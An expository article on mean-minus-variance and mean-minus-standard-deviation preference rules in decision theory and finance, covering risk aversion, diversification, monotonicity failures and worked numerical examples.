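# Preferences for the mean minus a measure of dispersion, and whether they reward diversification

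## Random payoffs, aversion to risk and the wish to diversify

A common way to value a risky prospect in decision theory and finance is to take its expected value and subtract a measure of how widely the result can vary. The best-known rule subtracts the variance, while others subtract the standard deviation or some other power of the variance. All of these rules penalise risk, but only some of them lead a person who follows them to spread money over several risks instead of staking it all on one.

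A payoff here means a random amount of money: a set of possible states of the world, each with a probability, and an amount for each state. The expected value or mean of a payoff X, written E[X], is the probability-weighted average of its amounts. The variance, Var(X), is the expected squared distance from that mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. All payoffs below have finite variance. The main family of rules is

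V(X) = E[X] − k Var(X)^p,

where k and p are positive numbers and k equals 1 except where another value appears. The subtracted part is the penalty. As a function of the variance v it is f(v) = v^p, and as a function of the standard deviation s it is h(s) = s^(2p). So p = 1 subtracts the variance, p = 1/2 the standard deviation, and p = 1/4 the square root of the standard deviation.

### The reference pair

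Two payoffs, simple enough to check by hand, serve as examples throughout. The payoff X is 1 for sure, and Y is 1 or 3 with equal chance. Both come from an example with power p = 1/4 in *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (He, Liu and Wang, 2026).

X has mean 1 and variance 0. Y has mean 2, and both of its amounts lie at distance 1 from that mean, so its variance and standard deviation are both 1. Since 0^p = 0 and 1^p = 1 for every positive p, V(X) = 1 − 0 = 1 and V(Y) = 2 − 1 = 1. Every preference in the family is therefore indifferent between X and Y, which makes the pair a convenient test for all powers. The tie depends on k, because with k = 1/2, Y would be worth 1.5.

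The tie is odd, because Y never pays less than X and half the time pays 2 more. The usual monotonicity condition requires only that a payoff at least as high in every state be at least as good, so a tie satisfies it, but few people offered these two payoffs would be indifferent between them.

### Weak and strong aversion to risk

"Risk averse" has two standard meanings, one weak and one strong. In *Risk-insurance parity*, Côté, Wang and Wu (2025) trace the weak meaning to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt in the 1960s and the strong one to Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz in 1970.

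Weak risk aversion requires only that receiving E[X] for sure be at least as good as receiving X. Every rule in the family satisfies this, because the sure amount E[X] has no variance and is worth exactly E[X], while X is worth E[X] less a penalty.

Strong risk aversion also covers comparisons between two risky payoffs. Under it, no mean-preserving spread, a change that makes a payoff more dispersed but leaves its mean alone, is an improvement. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, explain such a spread as replacing one or more of a lottery ticket's prizes with a further ticket whose expected value equals the prize. For instance, Y pays 1 or 3 with equal chance. If the 3 is replaced with a ticket that pays 2 or 4 with equal chance, the result pays 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 or 4 with probability 1/4 each. The mean is still 2, but the variance rises from 1 to 1.5.

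Rothschild and Stiglitz argued that three descriptions of "riskier" are equivalent: adding noise that averages zero for every value of the original payoff, moving probability from the middle to the tails, and making the payoff less attractive to everyone with a concave utility function (discussed below). Their proof contained an error. It relied on steps that shift probability among four amounts at a time, and Rahul Deb and Kyoungwon Seo showed in 2011 that sequences of these steps do not cover every case. Abe (2024), in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk*, recounts the repair and gives a direct proof for payoffs with finitely many amounts. For these payoffs, repeatedly moving probability from one amount to a lower and a higher one, as the ticket above does, is enough to cover every case.

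The noise Z that a spread adds to X is uncorrelated with X, so Var(X + Z) = Var(X) + Var(Z). A spread therefore never lowers the variance, and any rule that subtracts an increasing function of the variance from the mean is strongly risk averse. This holds for every positive p.

The converse fails, as Rothschild and Stiglitz stress. When two payoffs have the same mean, the one with the higher variance need not be a spread of the other. Let A pay 0 with probability 1/10 and 10 otherwise, and let B pay 5 or 13 with equal chance. Both have mean 9. The variance of A is 9 and that of B is 16, so the whole family prefers A, even though A can pay nothing and B always pays at least 5. Someone with utility min(x, 5) prefers B, which gives an expected utility of 5 against 4.5 for A. Someone with utility min(x, 10) prefers A, which gives 9 against 7.5 for B. Both utilities are concave and they disagree,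 so neither payoff is a spread of the other, and the family ranks far more pairs than strong risk aversion requires.

Strong risk aversion implies weak, because every payoff is a spread of its own mean, but the strong version is noticeably more demanding. Cohen (1995), in *Risk-Aversion Concepts in Expected- and Non-Expected-Utility Models*, repeats an example by Michael Landsberger and Isaac Meilijson. The first gamble wins or loses 1,000 with probability 0.498 each, wins or loses 2 million with probability 0.001 each, and otherwise pays nothing. The second wins or loses 2 million with probability 0.002 each and otherwise pays nothing. The second is a spread of the first, yet in almost every state it moves the result closer to the mean. Cohen suspects that many people who are averse to risk in the weak sense would choose the second. This is only a guess, but such people's preferences would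 be coherent.

### Mixing payoffs and tossing a coin

The definition of a wish to diversify comes from Dekel (1989), in *Asset Demands Without the Independence Axiom*. Take any collection of payoffs between which the decision maker is indifferent. A preference for diversification holds if every weighted average of them is at least as good as each of them. For two payoffs, with a weight λ between 0 and 1:

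if V(X) = V(Y), then V(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ V(X).

Indifference to mixing is allowed. Some older work demands that the mix be strictly better, but Dekel notes that the results hardly change.

A weighted average here means holding a fraction of each payoff, so that the amounts combine state by state. This is a different thing from tossing a coin to decide which payoff to receive whole, although both go by the name of "mixture" in the literature. Cohen's illustration is the simplest possible. Half of a sure amount x plus half of a sure amount y is a sure amount halfway between them, whereas a coin toss between the two yields x or y and is risky. On the reference pair the two operations give:

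| Payoff | Amounts and probabilities | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 for sure | 1 | 0 |
| Y | 1 or 3, each 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| Half of X plus half of Y | 1 or 2, each 1/2 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss between X and Y | 1 with 3/4, 3 with 1/4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The coin toss has the same mean as the mix and three times the variance. It is a spread of the mix, because replacing the mix's payoff of 2 with a ticket that pays 1 or 3 gives the coin toss. Dekel proves that the coin toss is always a spread of the mix. For any concave function u, the value of u at an average is at least the average of the values of u. This holds in each state, and therefore in expectation, so the coin toss is a spread of the mix by the equivalence of Rothschild and Stiglitz.

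A strongly risk-averse person therefore always likes the mix at least as much as the coin toss between X and Y. Whether that person likes the mix as much as X or Y alone depends on how the coin toss compares with each of those payoffs.

### Why the three notions agree under expected utility

Expected utility theory, the standard model of choice under risk, assigns a utility u(x) to each amount x and ranks payoffs by E[u(X)]. The function u is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points, so that

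u(λa + (1 − λ)b) ≥ λu(a) + (1 − λ)u(b)

for all amounts a and b and all weights λ. Each extra unit of money then adds no more utility than the one before. In this model weak risk aversion, strong risk aversion and the preference for diversification are all the same condition, namely concavity of u.

Weak risk aversion implies concavity because, for a payoff of a with probability λ and b otherwise, the left side of the inequality above is the utility of the mean and the right side is the expected utility. Concavity implies strong risk aversion. For each amount x that the original payoff can yield, adding noise with mean zero gives an expected utility of at most u(x), and averaging over x shows that the noise cannot raise expected utility overall. Strong risk aversion implies weak risk aversion, so the three conditions are equivalent.

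If u is concave, expected utility rewards diversification. Suppose X and Y have equal expected utility. In every state, the utility of the mix λX + (1 − λ)Y is at least λ times the utility of X's amount plus (1 − λ) times the utility of Y's, so the mix's expected utility is at least that of X and Y. For the converse, *From Sure to Strong Diversification* (Chateauneuf and Lakhnati, 2005) uses two payoffs that depend on a fair coin. One is a on heads and b on tails, and the other is the reverse. They have the same distribution and therefore equal expected utility, and half of each gives (a + b)/2 for sure. A preference for diversification then requires u((a + b)/2) ≥ u(a)/2 + u(b)/2. If u is continuous and this holds for all a and b, u is concave.

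These equivalences are textbook material. De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016) survey them in *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*. In *Diversification, convex preferences and non-empty core in the Choquet expected utility model*, Chateauneuf and Tallon (2002) extend the list to several narrower versions of diversification.

This works because expected utility is linear in probabilities. A coin toss between two equally valued payoffs is worth exactly as much as either, so anything at least as good as the coin toss is at least as good as each payoff. The mean minus the variance raised to a power p lacks this property. With p = 1, the coin toss between X and Y is worth 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, though each of them is worth 1. With p at about 2.41, the fair coin toss is worth 1, but a biased toss that selects Y one time in four is worth about 1.11. No positive p works for all odds, so no rule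 in the family is an expected-utility rule.

Outside expected utility, strong risk aversion still makes a person prefer the mix to the coin toss, but the person may like the coin toss less than either payoff. This second effect can be larger, which makes the mix worse than either payoff. Dekel proves that for continuous and monotonic preferences a wish to diversify still implies strong risk aversion, and gives a counterexample to the converse. The two kinds of risk aversion are also not equivalent outside expected utility. Cohen shows this for rank-dependent models, in which the weight of an outcome depends on its place in the order from worst to best.

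### When two payoffs are comparable

How much a mix reduces variance depends on how its parts move together. The covariance of X and Y, Cov(X, Y), is the expected product of their distances from their means, and

Var(λX + (1 − λ)Y) = λ² Var(X) + (1 − λ)² Var(Y) + 2λ(1 − λ) Cov(X, Y).

Two payoffs are antimonotonic if, whenever one is higher in state s than in state t, the other is no higher in s than in t. They are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, and their covariance is then zero. They are perfectly correlated if one equals a constant plus a positive multiple of the other, and the standard deviation of their mix is then the weighted average of their standard deviations.

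Principi, Wakker and Wang (2023) explain in *Anticomonotonicity for Preference Axioms* that antimonotonic pairs offer the most hedging, so these pairs look like the easiest case for diversification. A constant is both antimonotonic with and independent of every payoff, so the reference pair has both properties. It has them in a rather weak sense, because the sure payoff X offsets none of Y's movements and mixing it in only makes them smaller.

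How two payoffs move together matters, and so does the sense in which they are alike before they are mixed. Dekel's definition requires only that they be equally valued, which depends on the decision maker's rule. X and Y are equally valued under every rule in the family, but their means and variances differ.

A stricter requirement is that they have the same mean and variance. For example, Y and a payoff that is 0 with probability 1/5 and 2.5 otherwise both have mean 2 and variance 1. Every rule in the family therefore values them equally, although someone who dreads ending up with nothing would not.

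A stricter condition requires the payoffs to be identically distributed, meaning that they pay the same amounts with the same probabilities, though perhaps in different states. Y and 4 − Y are an example. The second pays 3 exactly when the first pays 1, and half of each pays 2 for sure. Any rule that depends only on probabilities and amounts must value such payoffs equally. Chateauneuf and Lakhnati require a wish to diversify only between identically distributed payoffs, and under their conditions this requirement is equivalent to strong risk aversion.

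If two payoffs have the same mean and the same variance σ², no rule in the family ranks a mix of them below either one. Their covariance is at most σ², so by the formula above the mix has a variance of at most (λ + (1 − λ))²σ² = σ². Its mean is unchanged, and its penalty is no larger. So if a rule in the family ranks a mix of two equally valued payoffs below them, their means must differ, and a larger penalty must exactly cancel the higher mean, as it does for X and Y.

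## Mean minus variance

With p = 1 the family becomes V(X) = E[X] − k Var(X), the expected value minus a multiple of the variance. The rule grew out of *Portfolio Selection* (Markowitz, 1952). Harry Markowitz began by rejecting the simpler rule of choosing whatever has the highest expected return. A portfolio's expected return is the weighted average of its securities' expected returns, so it can't exceed that of the best single security. An investor who follows the simpler rule puts everything into that security or, if several tie for first place, into any combination of them. Markowitz regarded diversification as "both observed and sensible", and because it is never strictly better under this rule, he rejected the rule both as a description of investors and as advice to them.

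Markowitz also considered a defense of maximizing expected return, from a 1938 book by John Burr Williams. In it, the investor spreads money over all the securities that share the highest expected return, and the law of large numbers makes the result almost certain. But Markowitz argued that the returns on securities are too closely correlated for this to work, so some variance always remains. The portfolio with the highest mean need not have the lowest variance, so an investor has to trade off mean against variance.

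### A partial ranking and a complete one

Markowitz proposed that investors treat mean return as desirable and variance as undesirable. They should discard a portfolio if another has a higher mean and no more variance, or less variance and no lower mean. He called the remaining portfolios efficient and left the choice among them to the investor.

This rule ranks one payoff above another only if its mean is at least as high and its variance at least as low. The ranking is incomplete: it does not order the two payoffs of the reference pair, because Y has both the higher mean and the higher variance, or their equal mix against either of them. Two payoffs tie only when they have the same mean and the same variance, and mixing them then never raises the variance. Markowitz made this point in a footnote, adding that the variance falls unless the two are perfectly correlated. The partial ranking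 therefore rewards diversification in Dekel's sense, but only because it has so few ties.

Subtracting k Var(X) from the mean completes the ranking. The number k is the amount of expected money that compensates for one more unit of variance. Any portfolio that maximises E[X] − k Var(X) is efficient, since a portfolio with a higher mean and no more variance would score higher. Different values of k pick out different efficient portfolios. If an investor puts a fraction w into Y and the rest into the sure payoff X, the mean is 1 + w and the variance is w², so the value is 1 + w − kw². The best w is 1/(2k), which puts all of the money in Y when k = 1/2, half when k = 1 and a quarter when k = 2.

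Markowitz allowed any utility that rises with the mean and falls with the variance, not only this formula. He remarked that an investor who cared about the standard deviation instead of the variance would still choose an efficient portfolio. He accepted that an efficient portfolio could be undiversified, since one security could have both the highest mean and the lowest variance, but he expected such cases to be rare. He also thought that considering variance led to the right kind of diversification. For example, a portfolio of sixty railway securities is poorly diversified because firms in one industry tend to do badly at the same time.

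### The exact gain from mixing

The earlier formula for the variance of a mix adds up λ² Var(X), (1 − λ)² Var(Y) and 2λ(1 − λ) Cov(X, Y). The variance of the difference between the payoffs is Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y), so 2 Cov(X, Y) can be replaced with Var(X) + Var(Y) − Var(X − Y). The coefficient of Var(X) is then λ² + λ(1 − λ) = λ, and that of Var(Y) is (1 − λ)² + λ(1 − λ) = 1 − λ. Hence

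Var(λX + (1 − λ)Y) = λ Var(X) + (1 − λ) Var(Y) − λ(1 − λ) Var(X − Y).

The mean of the mix is the weighted average of the two means. Subtracting k times the variance from it gives

V(λX + (1 − λ)Y) = λV(X) + (1 − λ)V(Y) + kλ(1 − λ) Var(X − Y).

If X and Y are equally valued, the mix is better than either by kλ(1 − λ) Var(X − Y). On the reference pair, Var(X − Y) = 1, so with k = 1 the equal mix gains 1/4 and has value 1.25, compared with 1 for X or Y alone.

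For weights strictly between 0 and 1, the gain is zero only when X and Y differ by a constant. Adding a constant to a payoff raises its value by that constant, so two equally valued payoffs that differ by a constant are the same payoff. Any such mix of two different, equally valued payoffs is therefore strictly better than both. The best mix is half and half, because λ(1 − λ) is largest at λ = 1/2.

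Dropping the formula's last term gives V(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λV(X) + (1 − λ)V(Y), so V is concave. Applying this inequality repeatedly extends it to mixes of any number of payoffs, as Dekel's definition requires.

The gain from mixing does not depend on hedging. Let W = 2Y + 1, which pays 3 when Y pays 1 and 7 when Y pays 3. W and Y are perfectly correlated, so neither hedges the other. W has mean 5 and variance 4, so with k = 1 it is worth 1, the same as Y. The equal mix pays 2 or 5, with mean 3.5 and variance 2.25, so it is worth 1.25. The gain arises because variance grows with the square of the stake, so the penalty for a stake halfway between two others is less than the average of their penalties. It is also strange that W and Y are worth the same, since W's lowest payoff equals Y's highest.

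Tossing a coin between X and Y has the opposite effect on variance. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, give the variance of a random choice that selects X with probability λ as

λ Var(X) + (1 − λ) Var(Y) + λ(1 − λ)(E[X] − E[Y])².

For the reference pair, the two variances average 0.5. Mixing subtracts 0.25 and the coin toss adds 0.25, which gives the variances of 0.25 and 0.75 found earlier.

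### Aversion to risk

Like every rule in the family, mean minus variance is strongly risk averse. A mean-preserving spread that adds noise Z lowers the value by k Var(Z). With k = 1, for example, Y is worth 1 and its earlier spread, which pays 1, 2 or 4, is worth 0.5. Markowitz's partial ranking is also strongly risk averse, as He and colleagues note.

Markowitz observed that an investor who cares only about mean and variance never accepts an actuarially fair bet. He suggested that a taste for gambling might depend on the third moment, the expected cube of the deviation from the mean. Unlike variance, the third moment distinguishes a small chance of a large gain from a small chance of a large loss.

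### Where the rule agrees with expected utility

No rule in the family is an expected-utility rule on all payoffs, but on a narrower class of payoffs mean minus variance agrees with one. Take the exponential utility u(x) = 1 − exp(−κx), with κ > 0, and suppose that every payoff has a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. As Johnstone and Lindley show, a payoff with mean μ and variance σ² then has expected utility

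1 − exp(−κμ + κ²σ²/2).

This rises exactly when μ − (κ/2)σ² rises, so it ranks normal payoffs in the same order as mean minus k times variance, with k = κ/2. Portfolios of jointly normal payoffs are also normal, so the two rankings agree on diversified portfolios too. A coin toss between normal payoffs is generally not normal, and the rankings of such coin tosses can differ.

It also fails for the reference pair. With k = 1, and so κ = 2, the certainty equivalent of Y under exponential utility is about 1.34, well above X.

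Quadratic utility is the other standard route to mean and variance, and it places no restriction on the distributions. Let u(x) = 2cx − x², which rises until x reaches c and then falls. Since E[X²] = Var(X) + E[X]²,

E[u(X)] = 2cE[X] − E[X]² − Var(X).

This depends only on the mean and the variance, but the term −E[X]² makes it a different function from E[X] − k Var(X). A person with quadratic utility needs 1/(2(c − μ)) units of extra mean to accept one more unit of variance. This amount rises with the mean μ, whereas under E[X] − k Var(X) it is always k. With c = 2, both payoffs of the reference pair have expected utility 3. Adding a sure 0.5 to each keeps them equal in mean minus variance, but changes their expected utilities to 3.75 for X and 2.75 for Y.

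Černý, Ruf and Schweizer (2025), in *Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences*, state how the two are connected. For a general k, V(X) is the largest value over all sure amounts η of

η + E[(X − η) − k(X − η)²].

In this expression, a person sets aside an amount η, counts it at face value and applies a quadratic utility to the rest. The expression simplifies to E[X] − kE[(X − η)²]. It is largest at η = E[X], where it equals E[X] − k Var(X). So the rule amounts to a quadratic utility that moves with the mean and whose peak is always 1/(2k) above the mean.

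### More money, lower value

Past that peak, extra money does harm. Mean minus variance therefore violates monotonicity. The standard example comes from Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*. There are four equally likely states, and k = 1:

| Payoff | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Mean | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
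| F | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| G | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.75 | 2.1875 | 0.5625 |

G pays the same as F in three states and one unit of money more in the fourth, but the rule ranks G lower because the extra unit raises the mean by 0.25 and the variance by 0.9375.

Adding a small amount ε to a payoff X in a state of probability q, where it pays x, raises the mean by qε and the variance by about 2q(x − E[X])ε. The value therefore changes by about qε(1 − 2k(x − E[X])), which is negative when x exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2k). The rule is monotone among payoffs that never exceed their mean by more than this amount. With k = 1 the limit is half a unit above the mean, and F and Y both exceed it.

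The insurance theorist Karl Borch made an older version of the objection in 1969, against every ranking by mean and variance. He showed that for any two different pairs of mean and standard deviation, there are two payoffs with those values that agree in one state and differ in the other, so no sensible person could be indifferent between them. Johnstone and Lindley illustrate this with two lottery tickets, one paying 25 or −5 with equal chance and the other 45 or −5. The two tie when k = 0.025, and the worse ticket ranks higher for any larger k. For mean 1 with standard deviation 0 and mean 2 with standard deviation 1, Borch's formulas give exactly the reference pair.

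Borch concluded that indifference curves in mean and variance cannot exist. Johnstone and Lindley think this conclusion is too strong and agree with David Baron's 1977 reply. If the preferences come from quadratic utility, one of Borch's payoffs must lie in the region where that utility decreases, and the contradiction disappears once such payoffs are excluded. The reply is sound, but it excludes high payoffs, which are often the ones an investor cares about most.

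The problem does not arise with normal payoffs either. If one normal payoff is never below another, the two must have the same variance, so the rule correctly favours the one with the higher mean.

The failure can also distort portfolio choice. Maccheroni and colleagues consider an investor with k = 5 who can borrow and who divides one unit of wealth between cash and a single risky asset. Per unit invested, cash returns 1, and the asset returns 0.97, 0.99, 1.01, 1.03 or 1.05, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The table below shows the best holding of the asset as its highest return increases and everything else stays the same. The last column gives the best holding under the monotone rule described in the next subsection.

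| Highest return | Mean minus variance | Monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 2.083 | 2.083 |
| 1.10 | 1.357 | 1.838 |
| 1.20 | 0.675 | 1.838 |
| 2.00 | 0.118 | 1.838 |
| 3.00 | 0.057 | 1.838 |

As the asset improves, the mean-variance investor sells nearly all of it.

### The monotone version

Suppose the owner of a payoff could throw part of it away. Someone who ranks payoffs by mean minus variance would sometimes want to, and the repair proposed by Maccheroni and colleagues gives a payoff the value it would have after the best such disposal. In the form used by Černý and colleagues,

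M(X) = the largest value of V(X − D) over all random amounts D ≥ 0.

M is monotone by construction. If X' is at least as high as X in every state, its owner can discard the difference and then do whatever was best for X.

Maccheroni and colleagues prove that the best disposal caps the payoff at the level t that solves E[max(t − X, 0)] = 1/(2k). Payoffs that never exceed their mean by more than 1/(2k) need no cap, so M and V agree on them. For F with k = 1, the cap is 2.5, because the shortfalls of 1.5 and 0.5 in the first two states average 0.5 over all four states. The capped payoff is 1, 2, 2.5, 2.5, with mean 2 and variance 0.375, so M(F) = 1.625.

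They introduced the functional in another form, as a cautious choice of probabilities. Let w multiply the probability of each state, with w ≥ 0 and E[w] = 1. Then

M(X) = the smallest value of E[wX] + (E[w²] − 1)/(4k) over all such w.

The first term is the mean of X under the altered probabilities, and the second penalizes departures from the original ones. If w could be negative, the minimum would be at w = 1 − 2k(X − E[X]), and the formula would return exactly E[X] − k Var(X). So mean minus variance gives negative weight to states where the payoff is more than 1/(2k) above its mean, which is why extra money in those states lowers the value. The repair's only change is to rule out negative weights. For F, the minimizing weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0, which give 1.25 + 0.375 = 1.625, as before.

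Among all monotone functionals that agree with V wherever V is monotone, M is the lowest and also the closest to V. Černý and colleagues' formula with η still holds for M if the quadratic utility is changed to stay flat after its peak instead of falling. This flattened utility is concave, so a spread cannot raise the value for any η, and M therefore remains strongly risk averse.

The preference for diversification also remains. Let D₁ and D₂ be the best disposals for X and Y. Since λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂ is never negative, it can be discarded from the mix λX + (1 − λ)Y, which leaves λ(X − D₁) + (1 − λ)(Y − D₂). Because V is concave, what remains is worth at least λM(X) + (1 − λ)M(Y). So M is concave too, and a mix of equally valued payoffs is at least as good as each. De Giorgi and Mahmoud give the general result that a concave value function always produces a preference for diversification.

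However, the gain is no longer always strict. On the reference pair, M(X) = 1. The cap for Y is 2, and capping Y leaves a payoff of 1 or 2, the same as the equal mix of X and Y, so Y and the mix are both worth 1.25. The mix beat Y under the original rule only because it removed part of Y's upside.

In *Time-consistent portfolio selection with monotone mean-variance preferences*, Wang, Chen and Liu (2025) point out that M still has a weakness, because it ignores all money above the cap. F and G have the same cap and become identical once capped, so M(F) = M(G), although G is plainly the better payoff. In *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoid this by requiring the weight w to stay above a chosen positive level, so that extra money always increases the payoff's value. With a minimum weight of 0.2 in every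 state, F is worth 1.735 and G 1.785. This version is still concave, because it is the smallest of a collection of functions linear in the payoff, so it too rewards diversification. However, the minimum weight is an extra parameter that has to be chosen, because the original rule does not determine it.

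## Mean minus standard deviation

With p = 1/2 the penalty is the standard deviation, written SD(X), and the rule becomes

V(X) = E[X] − k SD(X),

The standard deviation is an amount of money, like the mean, so k is a pure number. Counting in cents instead of dollars therefore leaves the ranking of payoffs unchanged. Under mean minus variance, the same switch changes the ranking unless k is also divided by 100.

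### Why a mix is never worse

Let X₀ = X − E[X] and Y₀ = Y − E[Y] be the centred payoffs, and let a and b be the standard deviations of X and Y. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on the covariance, which is the mean of X₀Y₀:

Cov(X, Y) ≤ ab.

To see why, suppose first that a and b are both positive. The square (bX₀ − aY₀)² is never negative, so neither is its mean, which equals 2a²b² − 2ab Cov(X, Y). Dividing by 2ab gives Cov(X, Y) ≤ ab. If a or b is zero, one payoff is constant and both sides are zero.

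Putting this ceiling into the formula for the variance of a mix gives

Var(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λ²a² + (1 − λ)²b² + 2λ(1 − λ)ab = (λa + (1 − λ)b)²,

and taking square roots gives

SD(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≤ λ SD(X) + (1 − λ) SD(Y).

The standard deviation is convex. Denneberg's *Premium Calculation* derives the corresponding result for sums, that the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, from the triangle inequality. The inequality applies because the standard deviation is the root-mean-square length of the centred payoff.

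For weights strictly between 0 and 1, the two sides are equal only when Cov(X, Y) = ab. If both payoffs are risky, this condition makes the mean of (bX₀ − aY₀)² zero, so bX₀ = aY₀ and each centred payoff is a positive multiple of the other. If either payoff is constant, the two sides are always equal.

The mean of a mix equals the weighted average of the means, so this rule is concave, like mean minus variance. A mix of any number of equally valued payoffs is therefore at least as good as each of them.

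### A mix that gains nothing and a mix that gains

The equal mix of the reference pair pays 1 or 2, with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5. With k = 1 it is worth 1, the same as X and Y. Every other mix is also worth 1, because putting a fraction w in Y adds w to both the mean and the standard deviation. Under mean minus variance, the equal mix was worth 1.25.

Someone who ranks payoffs by mean minus standard deviation is always indifferent between a risky payoff Y, a sure amount c of equal value, and any mix of the two. A mix with weight λ on Y has standard deviation λ SD(Y), so its value is λV(Y) + (1 − λ)c = c.

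Perfectly correlated payoffs also give a tie. The payoff 2Y − 1 is 1 or 5 with equal chance, so its mean is 3, its standard deviation is 2 and its value is 1. Half of it plus half of Y pays 1 or 4, which is also worth 1. With k = 1, any payoff with two equally likely amounts is worth the lower amount, because its standard deviation is half the gap between them. This is why Y is worth no more than a sure 1.

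Two uncorrelated payoffs with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 are each worth 2 − 1 = 1. Their equal mix also has mean 2, but its variance is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 and its standard deviation is about 0.71, so it is worth about 1.29. An equal mix of n such payoffs, all uncorrelated, is worth 2 − 1/√n, which approaches the mean of 2 as n grows.

Suppose two payoffs have this mean and standard deviation, and let ρ be their correlation, which is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. The equal mix is then worth 2 − √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 1 when ρ = 1, about 1.13 when ρ = 0.5 and 2 when ρ = −1. With mean minus standard deviation, the whole gain from mixing comes from imperfect correlation, whereas mean minus variance also rewards mixing when the correlation is perfect.

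### Small stakes

Multiplying a payoff by a positive stake α multiplies its standard deviation by α, so the penalty is proportional to the stake. Under mean minus variance, the penalty is proportional to the square of the stake. Uzi Segal and Avia Spivak introduced the general form of this distinction in *First order versus second order risk aversion* (1990).

Their definition uses the risk premium, which is the expected value of a risk minus the sure amount that is just as good. Let X be a non-constant risk with mean zero, and let π(α) be the premium for αX. As Cillo and Delquié (2013) state the definition in *Mean-Risk Analysis with Enhanced Behavioral Content*, risk aversion is first-order if π has a positive slope at α = 0 for every such X, and second-order if the slope there is zero and the second derivative is positive. Mean minus standard deviation has π(α) = kα SD(X), with slope k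 SD(X), so it is first-order. Mean minus variance has π(α) = kα² Var(X), so it is second-order.

For a bet that wins or loses the stake with equal chance, the premiums with k = 1 are:

| Stake | Premium under mean minus standard deviation | Premium under mean minus variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

A person with second-order risk aversion is almost neutral to risk at small stakes, unlike a person with first-order aversion. Epstein and Zin (1990), in *'First-order' risk aversion and the equity premium puzzle*, report a behavioural test from Segal and Spivak. A person with second-order aversion accepts every favourable bet at some small enough scale, while a person with first-order aversion rejects some favourable bets at every scale. For example, a bet that wins 1.2 or loses 1 with equal chance has a mean of 0.1 and a standard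 deviation of 1.1. With k = 1, a stake α in this bet is worth 0.1α − 1.21α² under mean minus variance, which is positive for any α below about 0.083. Under mean minus standard deviation it is worth 0.1α − 1.1α = −α, which is negative at every scale.

Someone who has no other risks and values payoffs by mean minus k standard deviations buys an asset X only if its price is below E[X] − k SD(X), and sells it short only if its price is above E[X] + k SD(X). With k = 1, this person neither buys nor shorts Y at any price between 1 and 3. Under mean minus variance, any price other than 2 makes some small trade worthwhile. Cillo and Delquié derive a similar no-trade interval for a rule whose penalty depends on the differences between pairs of outcomes. Because standard deviation is proportional to the size of a holding, the choice between cash and bonds is all-or-nothing under mean minus standard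 deviation.

The choice of dispersion measure also affects how much insurance people buy. Suppose a loss has mean m and standard deviation s, and full cover costs (1 + θ)m, where θ is the insurer's markup. Leaving a fraction r of the loss uninsured saves θmr. Under mean minus standard deviation, doing so adds a penalty of krs, so the person insures fully whenever ks exceeds θm. Under mean minus variance, the added penalty is kr²s², and the best r is θm/(2ks²) or 1, whichever is smaller, so the person leaves some of the loss uninsured whenever the markup is positive.

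Epstein and Zin cite Karl Borch's claim that people buy full insurance even at a markup. They add that investors seem to diversify less than expected utility predicts, but concede that transaction costs could explain this. Under expected utility, risk aversion is second-order wherever the utility function is twice differentiable and strictly curved. A kink in the function produces first-order risk aversion, but only for risks centred on the kink, and a concave function has at most countably many kinks.

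Epstein and Zin were interested in the gap between the returns on shares and on safe debt. In US data for 1889–1978, shares returned nearly 7 percent a year after inflation and debt 0.8 percent. Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott had shown in 1985 that a standard model with plausible aversion to risk could not produce both figures. Total consumption grows smoothly, so its risk is small, and the variance of a small risk is much smaller than its standard deviation. For example, a standard deviation of 0.04 means a variance of 0.0016. A premium proportional to the standard deviation can therefore be much larger than one proportional to the variance. With a first-order model, Epstein and Zin obtained a premium of 1.6 percent and a safe return of about 2.6 percent. This closes only part of the gap, but an earlier second-order model by Philippe Weil had given a premium of 1.31 percent with a safe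 return of 21.68 percent.

Under mean minus standard deviation, first-order aversion arises only when a person starts with no risk. If a person already holds a payoff with standard deviation a, adding an independent risk with standard deviation αb raises the total standard deviation from a to √(a² + α²b²). For small α the increase is about α²b²/(2a), which is proportional to the square of the stake. For someone who already holds Y, a stake of 0.1 in the bet above adds 0.01 to the mean and only about 0.006 to the standard deviation, so this person accepts the bet, while someone with only cash refuses it at any scale.

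### A free ticket worth less than nothing

Suppose someone offers a free ticket that pays a prize z with probability q and otherwise nothing. Its mean is qz and its standard deviation is z√(q(1 − q)), so

V = z(q − k√(q(1 − q))).

With k = 1 this is negative whenever q is below 1/2. A one-in-ten chance of 100 has mean 10 and standard deviation 30, so the rule values it at −20. It values a one-in-ten chance of a million at −200,000. A person who followed the rule would pay to avoid receiving either ticket.

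Under mean minus standard deviation, z multiplies the whole expression, so reducing the prize never turns a negative value positive. Mean minus variance also violates monotonicity, but with k = 1 it gives a one-in-ten ticket a positive value as long as the prize is below about 1.11. With standard deviation, a smaller k reduces the range of tickets that are rejected, but the value is still negative whenever q is below k²/(1 + k²). With k = 0.1, the rule rejects free tickets that win less than about 1 percent of the time. *Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that no positive multiple of the standard deviation gives a monotone rule.

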